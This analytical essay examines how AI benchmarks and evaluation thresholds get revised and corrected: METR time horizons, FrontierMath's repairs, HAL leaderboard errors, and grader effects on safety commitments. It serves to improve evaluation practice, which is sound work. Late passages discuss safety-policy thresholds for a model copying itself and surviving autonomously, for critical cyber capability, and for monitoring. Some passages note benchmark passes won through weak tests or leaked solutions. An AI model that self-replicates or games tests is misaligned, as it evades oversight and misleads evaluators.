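A shallower curve raises the time horizons of strong models and lowers those of weak ones. Suppose that a strong model passes 90% of one-hour tasks and that the suite has few tasks long enough for it to fail. The curve has to pass close to 90% at one hour, where the odds are 9 to 1, so $h^\beta=9$, where $h$ is the horizon in hours and $\beta$ is the slope. A slope of 1 gives a horizon of 9 hours. If the penalty lowers the slope to 0.9, the horizon rises to 11.5 hours. For a weak model that passes 10% of one-hour tasks, the curve has to pass close to 10% at one hour, and the same change in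 slope lowers the horizon from 6.7 minutes to 5.2.

Correcting the mistake therefore lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. It raised the 80% horizons for all models, because those depend directly on the slope. Since 50% horizons fell for strong models and tended to rise for weak ones, the correction should also have made the trend slightly less steep.

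Other defensible choices would have moved the estimates further. Barry tried many of them, and paid particular attention to Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at just under 12 hours:

| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Private tasks only | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
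| Allowing for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower for the strongest models, with anything from 0% to 60% possible |
| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

One of his tests shows that the standard curve can give a model a shorter horizon when its results improve. He changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. In the original data, the model occasionally failed very easy tasks. A steep curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve was shallow. Without them, the curve could fall more steeply and reach 50% success at a shorter task length.

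Few tasks were long enough to constrain the curve at longer task lengths. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a METR employee, counts 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The gap between private and public tasks has a similar cause. Opus 4.6 did very well on four public machine-learning tasks that had often defeated Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. He suspects that the model is good at that kind of problem, and that a handful of tasks can move a horizon by hours.

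METR was right to make the 20% correction, even though it is small next to these uncertainties. The published confidence intervals already included the uncertainty about the sample of tasks, but they didn't account for the mistake, which inflated the horizons of the newest models in particular. The wide range of other results is also a reason not to adopt each improvement as it comes along. Barry found that a single slope for all models predicted held-out results better than METR's separate slopes. If METR adopted a single slope and then a better curve, the horizons of the leading models could change twice more without any new evidence about them.

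### Trend and level

Two reanalyses from autumn 2026 tested different assumptions behind the estimates. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 models, replacing the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore required only a little more ability, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, required much more.

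The estimates for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes changed most, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves and the old one nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also plotted their estimates of ability without converting them to minutes, choosing the scale to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The two sets of points were almost identical.

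The result weakens the evidence for faster growth since 2023. The two GPT-4 versions, which account for most of the steeper slope in the seven-model fit, have horizons between 3.5 and 8.5 minutes. In that range, a slight change in measured ability can produce a large change in the horizon, so the 35% and 57% falls in their horizons may reflect a fairly small difference between the two versions of the suite.

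ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, questioned the human completion times behind METR's estimates. METR treats these times as exact, although some come from only one or two people, and it ignores people who tried a task and failed. Including the failures raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

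If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length. For example, if the true time is proportional to $t^{\gamma}$, where $t$ is METR's estimate of the task time, the true doubling time is METR's doubling time divided by $\gamma$. With $\gamma=1.1$, a doubling time of 131 days becomes 119 days.

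ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. In that case, $\gamma$ would be above 1 and progress would have been faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The doubling time is therefore more robust than the estimates of individual models' horizons, but less robust than a 10% limit suggests. Both reanalyses used METR's tasks, so neither tested how different tasks would affect the results. When METR changed the tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, and its estimates of individual horizons changed by as much as 57%. Forecasters can rely on rapid exponential growth in time horizons for this kind of work, but a difference between doubling times of 130 and 165 days may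 reflect the choice of tasks rather than AI progress.

### The November 2026 update

By May the suite's tasks were too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart that month and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published results from new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

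A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is shorter than version 1.1's trend of 131 days since 2023, but longer than its trend of 89 days since 2024. Neither comparison shows that progress sped up or slowed down, because the tasks, the models and the period all differ. In news coverage, Faisal writes that the original chart showed a doubling roughly every four months, but the original figure was about seven months. Four months is close to version 1.1's figure for models since 2023.

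Time horizons are easier to keep comparable than most benchmark scores when the tasks change. Epoch AI's index can place a new benchmark on its scale only if some models have been tested on both that benchmark and others in the index. METR's scale is in hours of human work, so a new task can be placed on it once someone knows how long the task takes people. In principle, two task suites could give comparable horizons even if no model had been tested on both.

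This works only if an hour means the same in both suites. According to Faisal, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. These may be rough. Barry compared METR's estimates for the older suite with measured times where METR had both, and concluded that about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Random errors partly cancel over many tasks, but they won't cancel if the estimates tend to be too high or tend to be too low.

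Suppose the leading horizon appears to double five times in 18 months, or once every 3.6 months, but people need only half as long as estimated for the newest and longest tasks. The latest models' horizons are then twice as long as they should be, and the true count is four doublings, or one every 4.5 months. If the estimates for the older tasks were too long by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis. It changes here because older models' horizons depend on shorter tasks, many of which people were timed doing.

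Models tested on both suites are the best check on such an error. A model with a true horizon of six hours should score about six hours on either suite, so if several models score twice as high on the new one, its task lengths are probably overestimated. This comparison is useful only for models with horizons well above the shortest new tasks and well below the old suite's 16-hour limit. That range is narrow, and even within it, most of the old suite's long tasks have estimated rather than measured lengths. Paying people to do a random sample of the new tasks would give firmer evidence, but it would be slow and expensive for tasks that take about a working week.

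The figures also apply only to tasks with checkable answers. METR added some tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could use, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough. Faisal reports an analysis by the author Ramez Naam of internal data from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By Naam's estimate, 80% time horizons on those companies' real tasks are about 9 and 16 minutes, between 33 and 41 times shorter than those extrapolated from METR's chart, and the gap has roughly tripled since June. If that is right, both the length of time horizons and their growth rate depend on the kind of work, and no method of linking METR's two suites would remove the gap.

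### Compared with statistical agencies

METR's January revision compares well with the 1994 redesign of the US unemployment survey, and METR provided more evidence and documentation than many statistical offices do. It measured the same models with the old and new methods, tested one of the changes separately, and published its reasons for leaving models out. Its website lets readers switch between versions 1.0 and 1.1 and includes a dated log of updates. On the joined chart, METR coloured the three early models differently to show that their estimates came from the old version.

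METR's choice of which models to re-run was weaker. It understandably concentrated on the frontier, but it re-ran no models from before 2023, so the re-runs don't cover the start of the long trend. METR also announced the version 1.1 method at the same time as the new growth rate, though it did say that it expected to make further changes.

The March correction is harder for an outsider to trace. METR logged it in one line, and Barry explained the cause later that month. METR kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1" for the corrected figures, although some had fallen by up to a fifth. An article from February and another from April can therefore give different horizons for the same model, both labelled version 1.1. Adding a third part to the version number, as Artificial Analysis did with 4.1.1 when it changed graders, would have distinguished them.

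Old figures can also remain in explanatory text. After the May update, the FAQ on METR's page still listed GPT-5's time horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, the version 1.0 estimate, even though version 1.1 had raised it to 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

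## Correcting errors in published benchmarks

Readers could easily miss METR's March correction. Statistical agencies handle mistakes under written rules, separate from those for planned revisions, because a mistake misleads people until somebody fixes it or warns them.

### How agencies treat mistakes

Statistics Poland's *The statistical data revision policy and publication errors treatment policy* has separate documents for revisions and errors. It also includes a yearly calendar of revisions to labour-market figures, but an agency can't schedule errors this way.

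The Welsh Government covers planned revisions and errors in a single policy. Staff announce the date of a planned revision in advance and explain any substantial change of method before the new figures appear. They publish the revision however small its effect. When they find an error, they first decide whether it matters. The head of the section and the head of statistical standards decide together whether to change or withdraw the figures, and the Chief Statistician has the final say.

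If the error is only a typo, staff correct the document and repost it. If it is substantial or could do harm, they alert users while still preparing new figures, then publish the figures as soon as they can to the same audience as before. The corrected release keeps its reference number, with "(R)" added. Staff must also correct every other publication that uses the figures.

Under the policy, an error matters if correcting it would significantly improve people's decisions; there is no numerical threshold. It is better for a benchmark maintainer to check whether a mistake could change a comparison people make with the scores, such as a ranking or a rate of progress, than to ignore every mistake smaller than the margin of error. METR's penalty-term mistake was within that margin and would have been ignored, even though it inflated the newest models' time horizons the most.

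### FrontierMath's first corrections

FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, is Epoch AI's benchmark of original mathematics problems. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours to solve. Version 1 had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4, and all but 12 were private. A program checks each final answer against an answer key, so if the key is wrong, any model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong.

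When Epoch AI first released the benchmark, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors and planned to fix them as they came to light. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes fixes made in January 2026 to two private Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI re-graded the saved answers. The other had a faulty statement, so models had to try it again, but Epoch AI re-ran only those that had scored above 10% on Tier 4.

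Repairing two of the 48 private problems, each worth 2.1 points, raised the scores of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort by 4.2 points. Three other entries, including GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort, gained 2.1 points each. The repairs therefore changed the gap between GPT-5.2's high and extra-high settings by 2.1 points.

Epoch AI also corrected a public problem whose wording was wrong. Several models had correctly answered the question as originally written, but Epoch left their scores unchanged because the public set is only for illustration, and it said so in the changelog. This was a reasonable way to judge whether the error mattered.

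### The move to version 2

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a warning on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark's main page. An AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. Like the Welsh statisticians, it alerted users before it had a replacement, and it promised new scores after human review.

Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, it corrected or removed 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, six times the share it first estimated. It kept the version 1 results online and marked them as old.

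Version 1 had scores for 92 models on Tiers 1–3 and 62 on Tier 4, according to a copy of the results in parse.bot's *epoch.ai API*. In posts collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI said that it began re-scoring with "a selection of notable models" and that others would follow.

The errors had also affected conclusions people drew from the scores. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that models of GPT-5's generation could solve at most about 70% of FrontierMath, even with repeated attempts. Some of the remaining problems may have been impossible to solve as written. Under the Welsh policy, staff would have to update estimates like this as well as the scores.

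### Did the rankings stay the same?

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that model rankings on version 2 were similar but scores were higher across the board. It did not give any model's scores on both versions. The new leader on version 2, Claude Fable 5, scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In April, GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 52.4% and 39.6% on the same tiers of version 1. A reader who put these scores on one chart would see a jump of 35 points on Tiers 1–3 and 48 points on Tier 4 in seven weeks.

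The repairs alone could explain all of that jump on Tiers 1–3, but not on Tier 4. GPT-5.5 Pro had solved 152 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. If it had failed all 123 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, and could solve every one after the repair, it would have 275 of the remaining 285, or 96%. On Tier 4, it had solved 19 of 48. Under the same assumption, the 12 corrected problems would bring it to 31 of the remaining 41, or 76%. Fable 5 scored 88%, and at least those 12 extra points must come from a better model or from luck on the unchanged problems.

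It is plausible that correcting errors leaves the rankings unchanged. If an error makes a problem impossible for every model, each model loses about the same fraction of its score. A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that the old scores were sound.

On Tier 4, rankings are also too noisy to test the statement well. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on version 1, or 18 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.5 Pro solved one more problem, and its score had a standard error of 7.1 points, so we would learn little if the two models changed places on version 2.

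Epoch AI could test the statement on the 203 problems that it neither corrected nor removed. It already has the old models' results on them, so it could rank every model on those problems alone and compare the ranking with version 1's. This would need no new runs and would include retired models. It would also avoid the random variation that new runs add to older models' published version 2 scores. GPT-5 Pro's version 2 score, for example, comes from a run that began on the day of the release.

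Other sites don't always update a score when its source does. In October, LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* still listed GPT-5.5 Pro's version 1 score of 39.6%, ranking it eleventh among models tested on version 2. If the model had failed all seven of the removed problems, removing them would by itself raise its score to 46.3%, level with the models in ninth and tenth place. Each repaired problem that it could now solve would add another 2.4 points.

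### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from Princeton University, ranks agents by accuracy and cost on nine benchmarks. Liu recalculated some of its results from the published logs and found three errors.

The first error was in the costs. HAL's software logged some model calls twice, once in a wrapper library and once in the model provider's own code, and added both to the total. Reported usage was exactly double in 70 of 134 logged runs and correct in 46. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 is listed at $149.98 but cost $74.99. Because only some costs were doubled, an agent could look more expensive than a rival that actually cost more. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* labels an agent "Pareto optimal" if no other agent is both cheaper and more accurate, and a doubled cost can wrongly remove that label.

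The second error was in the grading of TAU-bench Airline, in which agents change flight bookings for simulated customers. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose agent, the Generalist, often sent a closing message and stopped without triggering that ending, and HAL recorded those conversations as failures. The grader checked 98% of the conversations of Tool-Calling, an agent built for the benchmark, but only 51% of the Generalist's.

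On the 41 tasks that involve the airline's database, the Generalist scored 30% and trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points over nine models. Liu replayed the ungraded conversations under the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's score rose to 43%, and the overall gap disappeared. The effect differed between models:

| Model | Tool-Calling, all graded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all graded |
|---|---|---|---|
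| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |

Each Generalist score for a single model comes from only 40 to 82 conversations, so o3's remaining 11-point gap could be chance.

The new scores are fairer, but they are not a good measure of how well the Generalist serves customers. Most of its gain came from tasks that only require looking something up. The benchmark passes an agent on such a task if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing could pass. On tasks that require a change to a booking, the Generalist's score rose only from 28% to 33%. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* also warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or instructions.

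The third error was in the records of agents' actions. The grader checks a result by carrying out the correct actions itself, and HAL saved these in the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the complete correct sequence appeared even though the agent had used no tools. Anyone who used these records to train a model or count an agent's actions would partly be using the grader's actions.

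Liu reported all three errors on 3 September. HAL's maintainers reproduced them, added notes dated 5 October to the leaderboard, and replied two days later. The notes explain that the costs are too high by differing amounts and that the Generalist's scores are a lower bound, not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. They also include instructions for cleaning the records. At the start of November, the costs, scores and records were still unchanged.

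### A note or a new number

A note is quick, keeps old citations valid and avoids replacing one mistake with another. Liu's September analysis, for example, had missed 73 Generalist conversations that the grader had checked, and Liu posted a correction on 2 November. If HAL had copied the September figures into its leaderboard, it would have had to change them again within two months.

Even when a note marks scores as not comparable, a leaderboard sorted by score still ranks them against each other. Among 27 runs of the two agents, grading every conversation reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs. People also repeat scores without the note, as happened with GPT-5.5 Pro's old FrontierMath score. Liu suggests including a machine-readable list of errors in the downloadable dataset. This would reach more users than a notice on a web page, but not those who already have a copy.

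The better choice depends on how well the maintainer knows the right number. For most of HAL's costs, the maintainers can get it from the logs by leaving out the repeated calls. They should replace those costs and keep the old ones in an archive. The Generalist's scores are less certain. When Liu tested the replay on conversations that HAL had already graded, it matched the recorded result for 97% of Tool-Calling's but only 84% of the Generalist's. Nearly all of the Generalist's mismatches were passes that the replay marked as failures, so its true score may be above 43%. HAL could show the re-graded score as an estimate, or leave the Generalist unranked on this benchmark until somebody runs it again.

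Sometimes a maintainer has to withdraw a result. HAL had already done this with a third airline agent, after finding that the worked examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test. Recalculating scores from the saved attempts could not show how the agent would have done without those examples.

HAL's maintainers may not have time for all this. They archived the software in July, and Princeton University's *HAL* says they have paused adding new models. But removing the doubled costs from display would take little work and would mislead fewer people than showing a wrong number with a note.

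Princeton takes a third approach to the faults in the airline tasks. It publishes results for all 50 tasks and for the 26 without known faults, with a link between the two, so readers can check an old score and also find one that excludes the tasks with known faults.

### Audits that look only at failures

When a strong model fails a task, the fault is often in the task, so checking those failures is an efficient way to find errors. But this mainly finds errors that cause models to fail, and it misses cases where a grader passes incorrect work.

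Suppose a model truly solves a share $p$ of the tasks, and the grader fails a share $f$ of correct attempts and passes a share $g$ of incorrect ones. Its published score is

$$S=p(1-f)+(1-p)g.$$

An audit that fixes only the wrongly failed attempts raises this to $p+(1-p)g$, which is still above the true score. With $f=10\%$ and $g=20\%$, two invented models would score:

| | Strong model | Weak model | Gap |
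|---|---|---|---|
| Published score | 69% | 48% | 21 |
| Wrong failures fixed | 76% | 52% | 24 |
| Both kinds of error fixed | 70% | 40% | 30 |

The strong model's published score was only one point too low, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The one-sided audit makes that score six points too high. If the maintainer re-marks only the strong model's attempts, the strong model gets 76% while the weak model stays at 48%.

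Correcting grading errors for only some models can bias comparisons between them. A Princeton team may have introduced this bias when it declared CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, solved. Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a new harness, and better still after the team graded its work by hand and fixed a few errors. If earlier agents didn't get the same check, part of the improvement came from more careful grading. Epoch AI's January re-run of one problem also left out models that had scored below 10%, but each could have gained at most 2.1 points, and probably few would have solved the problem.

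An audit by OpenAI suggests that passes on faulty tasks can be common. It covered the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended in February. An automated review of models' attempts, task details and records of failures flagged 200 tasks as broken, and human reviewers identified 249. The leading model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. Only 482 tasks were free of faults by the human count, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of those passes may be deserved, because a capable model can guess what an unclear task requires. Others may come from weak tests or leaked solutions, and an audit of failures would miss those passes.

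Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* describes a public test set that lets some incorrect solutions pass. Liu cites UTBoost, a project that found the same fault in SWE-bench and changed its rankings by adding tests. Correct answers can also mislead. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

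Rising scores don't prove that an audit was one-sided. FrontierMath's answers are usually hard to guess, so its errors would mostly have caused correct work to be marked wrong, and even a balanced audit would probably have raised its scores. On a coding benchmark with tests weak enough to pass incorrect code, a balanced audit could lower scores.

### What an even-handed audit would sample

A maintainer needs random samples of passes and failures from weak and strong models by several developers. Reviewers should not know which model made an attempt or how the grader marked it. They should also check some tasks regardless of any model's result, and include attempts that never reached the grader. Liu recommends that leaderboards show what share of each agent's attempts the grader checked, which would have made HAL's ungraded conversations easy to notice.

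The two samples also give an estimate of the true score. If $e_P$ is the share of sampled passes that were wrong and $e_F$ the share of sampled failures that were wrong, then

$$\hat p=S(1-e_P)+(1-S)e_F.$$

Suppose the strong model in the table made 1,000 attempts, with 690 passes and 310 failures. Reviewers who checked 100 of each would expect to find about 9 wrong passes and 23 wrong failures. The formula then gives a corrected score of about 70%, with a standard error of about two points. Reviewing 200 attempts instead of all 1,000 is therefore enough to show that the one-sided figure of 76% is too high.

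If reviewers check 60 random passes and find no errors, up to about 5% of all passes could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Reviewers can also miss faults. According to Gabor, people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, but the maintainers still had to repair almost a third of the tasks for version 2.1. A second group of reviewers should therefore check a sample of the corrections before a benchmark's maintainers publish new scores.

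## Scores that trigger safety commitments

Correcting a leaderboard score gives readers better information and doesn't require anyone to act. But if a contract, law or safety policy refers to a number, changing how it is calculated can change what somebody has to do. A higher price index raises pensions tied to it, and strong results on tests of hacking skill can delay a model's release.

Small changes in grading matter more when a commitment sets a fixed limit on a score. Suppose a company has promised not to release a chatbot that breaks its safety rules in more than 5% of test replies. A new grader that moves the measured rate from 4.9% to 5.1% would block the release, even though the difference would barely show on a chart. The company also has an interest in which grader it uses, so outsiders will be suspicious of a change that helps it, even a sound one.

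### Price indices in contracts

Many American rents, wages and pensions rise with the official consumer price index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally doesn't revise published index figures when it improves its methods, but it does revise the seasonally adjusted ones for up to five years. It therefore advises people to use the unadjusted index in contracts, name the exact series and agree in advance what happens if the Bureau changes it.

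An error in the index can still lead to corrections of past payments. In 2000 the Bureau found that a mistake in the housing part of the index had made inflation look slightly too low. As a result, Social Security benefits had risen by 2.4% at the end of 1999 instead of 2.5%. Congress passed a law to make up the difference, about a dollar a month on a $1,000 benefit.

Britain's Retail Prices Index (RPI) has a flawed formula. For part of its basket, the RPI averages the ratios of new prices to old ones. Suppose one shirt goes from £10 to £20 in a year and another goes from £20 to £10. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.25, so the index rises by 25%. If both prices go back the following year, the index rises by another 25% and ends up 56% higher, even though both prices are back where they started. A geometric mean, which here is the square root of the product of the two ratios,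 would show no change in either year.

In January 2013 the national statistician, Jil Matheson, concluded that the RPI's formula fell short of international standards. She kept it because many long-term agreements relied on the index, and her office published a second index with a better formula. The RPI has since risen roughly a percentage point a year faster than CPIH, the measure the office now prefers, partly because of the formula. If inflation is 3% a year on one measure and 2% on the other, a payment linked to the higher one is about 22% larger after 20 years.

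The main obstacle to fixing the RPI has been the government's inflation-linked bonds. A 2007 law requires the finance minister's consent for any change that would materially harm holders of certain bonds, and in 2020 the minister refused to consent before the last of those bonds matures in 2030. From February 2030 the statisticians plan to calculate the RPI with CPIH's data and methods. Contracts that name the RPI will still work, but holders of longer bonds will get less than they expected, with no compensation. Three large pension funds challenged the plan in court and lost in 2022.

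Under *The statistical data revision policy*, Statistics Poland does not reissue a figure that its president was legally required to announce by a deadline, even if better information arrives later. This exemption does not cover mistakes. The office continues to revise its other statistics. After a census, for example, it recalculates recent population figures and keeps the old and new versions equally available.

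This approach suits payments, because a pension paid in 2019 is already settled and both sides benefit from leaving it alone. A safety verdict is different because people may still be using the model years later. A company can keep the original verdict on record, as Poland would, but if a better test shows that the model is dangerous, the earlier pass doesn't justify keeping it in use.

### How a better grader can reverse a verdict

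A safety benchmark might send a chatbot thousands of prompts that invite harmful answers, and have a second model mark each reply as acceptable or as a violation. The second model makes mistakes of both kinds. If the true violation rate is $\pi$, the grader catches a share $s$ of the violations, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the acceptable replies, the measured rate is

$$q=s\pi+f(1-\pi).$$

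For example, if a chatbot's true violation rate is 5%, 1,000 replies contain 50 violations. On average, an old grader with $s=0.70$ and $f=0.01$ catches 35 of them and wrongly flags 9.5 acceptable replies, so it measures 4.5%. A new grader with $s=0.95$ and $f=0.005$ catches 47.5 and wrongly flags 4.75, so it measures 5.2%. If the limit is 5%, the chatbot passes under the old grader but fails on the same replies under the new one, which makes fewer errors of both kinds.

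Solving the formula for the true rate gives

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}.$$

A measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 5.8% under the old grader and 4.8% under the new one. The improved grader has therefore tightened the commitment by one percentage point, although the threshold in the policy is still 5%. Ignoring sampling noise, every chatbot with a true rate between 4.8% and 5.8% would pass under the old grader and fail under the new one.

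False alarms matter most when violations are rare. When the true violation rate is 0.1%, the new grader measures about 0.6%, and roughly five in six of its flags are wrong. If a policy set the limit at 0.1%, even a chatbot that never broke a rule would normally fail.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses both absolute and relative limits. In version 1.0, released in December 2024, a system earned the top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its replies were violations. The four lower grades compared its violation rate with the rate of a reference built from small open models. "Very Good" required less than half the reference rate, "Good" allowed up to 1.5 times that rate, "Fair" allowed up to three times, and anything higher was "Poor".

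A relative limit gives some protection against a change of grader. If there are no false alarms, a grader that catches more violations raises both systems' measured rates by the same factor, so $s$ cancels out of the ratio. But false alarms push the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference has a true rate of 2% and a chatbot has 0.8%, a ratio of 0.40, which deserves "Very Good". The old grader in the example would give a ratio of 0.65 and the new one 0.53, so the chatbot gets "Good" from both. $s$ also cancels only if the grader catches the same share of each system's violations. The limit also changes if the maintainer picks a different reference.

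### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

The large AI developers have published frameworks that link dangerous abilities to precautions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have drawn on these frameworks, so a company that rewords a voluntary threshold may also have to consider its legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026).

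Most of the main thresholds describe a danger in words rather than setting a score. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

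No single test measures whether a model has Critical cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. It based this judgment on preliminary test results and expert opinion. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring. Acting when it can't rule out a danger makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous model, but more likely to restrict one that falls short of the threshold.

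Such restrictions delay development and raise computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for the latest models it meant to deploy. The largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. A security incident involving Hugging Face also prompted these steps, so they were not entirely due to the verdict on Astra, but they give an idea of the delay and expense a false failure could cause.

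Some thresholds have a fixed base period, as a price index does. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch quotes a High threshold for biological and chemical weapons that depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous task with those tools, 20% could with last year's model, and 28% can with this year's. The new model is 18 percentage points above the 2021 baseline but only 8 above last year's model. If the baseline moved forward every year, each model could add a little without ever reaching the threshold.

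OpenAI's 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework also dropped a whole category, persuasion, saying that the risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi, a newsletter writer who follows AI closely, quotes the old Critical threshold, which covered content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief. Zvi found OpenAI's reason for dropping the category unconvincing. A model that crossed the old persuasion threshold would no longer trigger any commitments under the framework.

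The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" by the harm that a model could enable, and sets alert thresholds below those levels using scores on particular tests. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for a level of hacking ability, but Google judged that it had not reached the level itself. A false alarm at the alert threshold does little harm, because it leads to a closer look rather than a halt.

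### How Anthropic's thresholds have changed

Anthropic's first policy specified tasks for testing how well models could work on their own, but in 2024 the company used new tasks without first amending the policy. Anthropic (2026) discloses this in its log of updates. It argues that the new tasks better measured the intended standard, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It also argues that an ambiguity in the old policy left it unclear whether an amendment was needed. The log gives no results for the original tasks, so readers can't check whether those tasks would have led to the same verdict.

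In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying tests in advance and instead required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve them in advance was impractical, and fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified. Under the same update, a model that could copy itself and survive on its own no longer triggered stronger safeguards, only further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought this ability, at the level it had set, was dangerous enough to justify stronger safeguards.

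The consequences of crossing a threshold have changed too. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let Anthropic deploy a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. If Anthropic couldn't install the safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk by other means until it could. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

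Anthropic has worded its threshold for automated AI research three ways in 2026. The February version referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. In April, Anthropic clarified that this meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice researchers' productivity. Under the July version, models meet the threshold if they can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, with automation plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

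The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. If $r$ is the actual rate, $r_0$ the expected rate and $r_{\max}$ the fastest earlier one, the condition is

$$r\ge 2\max(r_0,\,r_{\max}).$$

Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 10 points a year on some scale. Progress would have slowed to 5 without AI, but AI's help keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace, yet the threshold requires 20. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should identify research that speeds up its own progress and keeps accelerating, and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. This is a fair argument, but the change makes the threshold harder to meet whenever progress would otherwise have slowed. Also, nobody can observe $r_0$, the rate of progress without AI's help.

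Anthropic gives a reason for each change and keeps the earlier versions online with most of the changes marked (Anthropic, 2026), so readers can compare the wordings. But the changelog doesn't give a verdict on any model under both an old and a new wording, so readers can't tell from it whether a change affected a decision.

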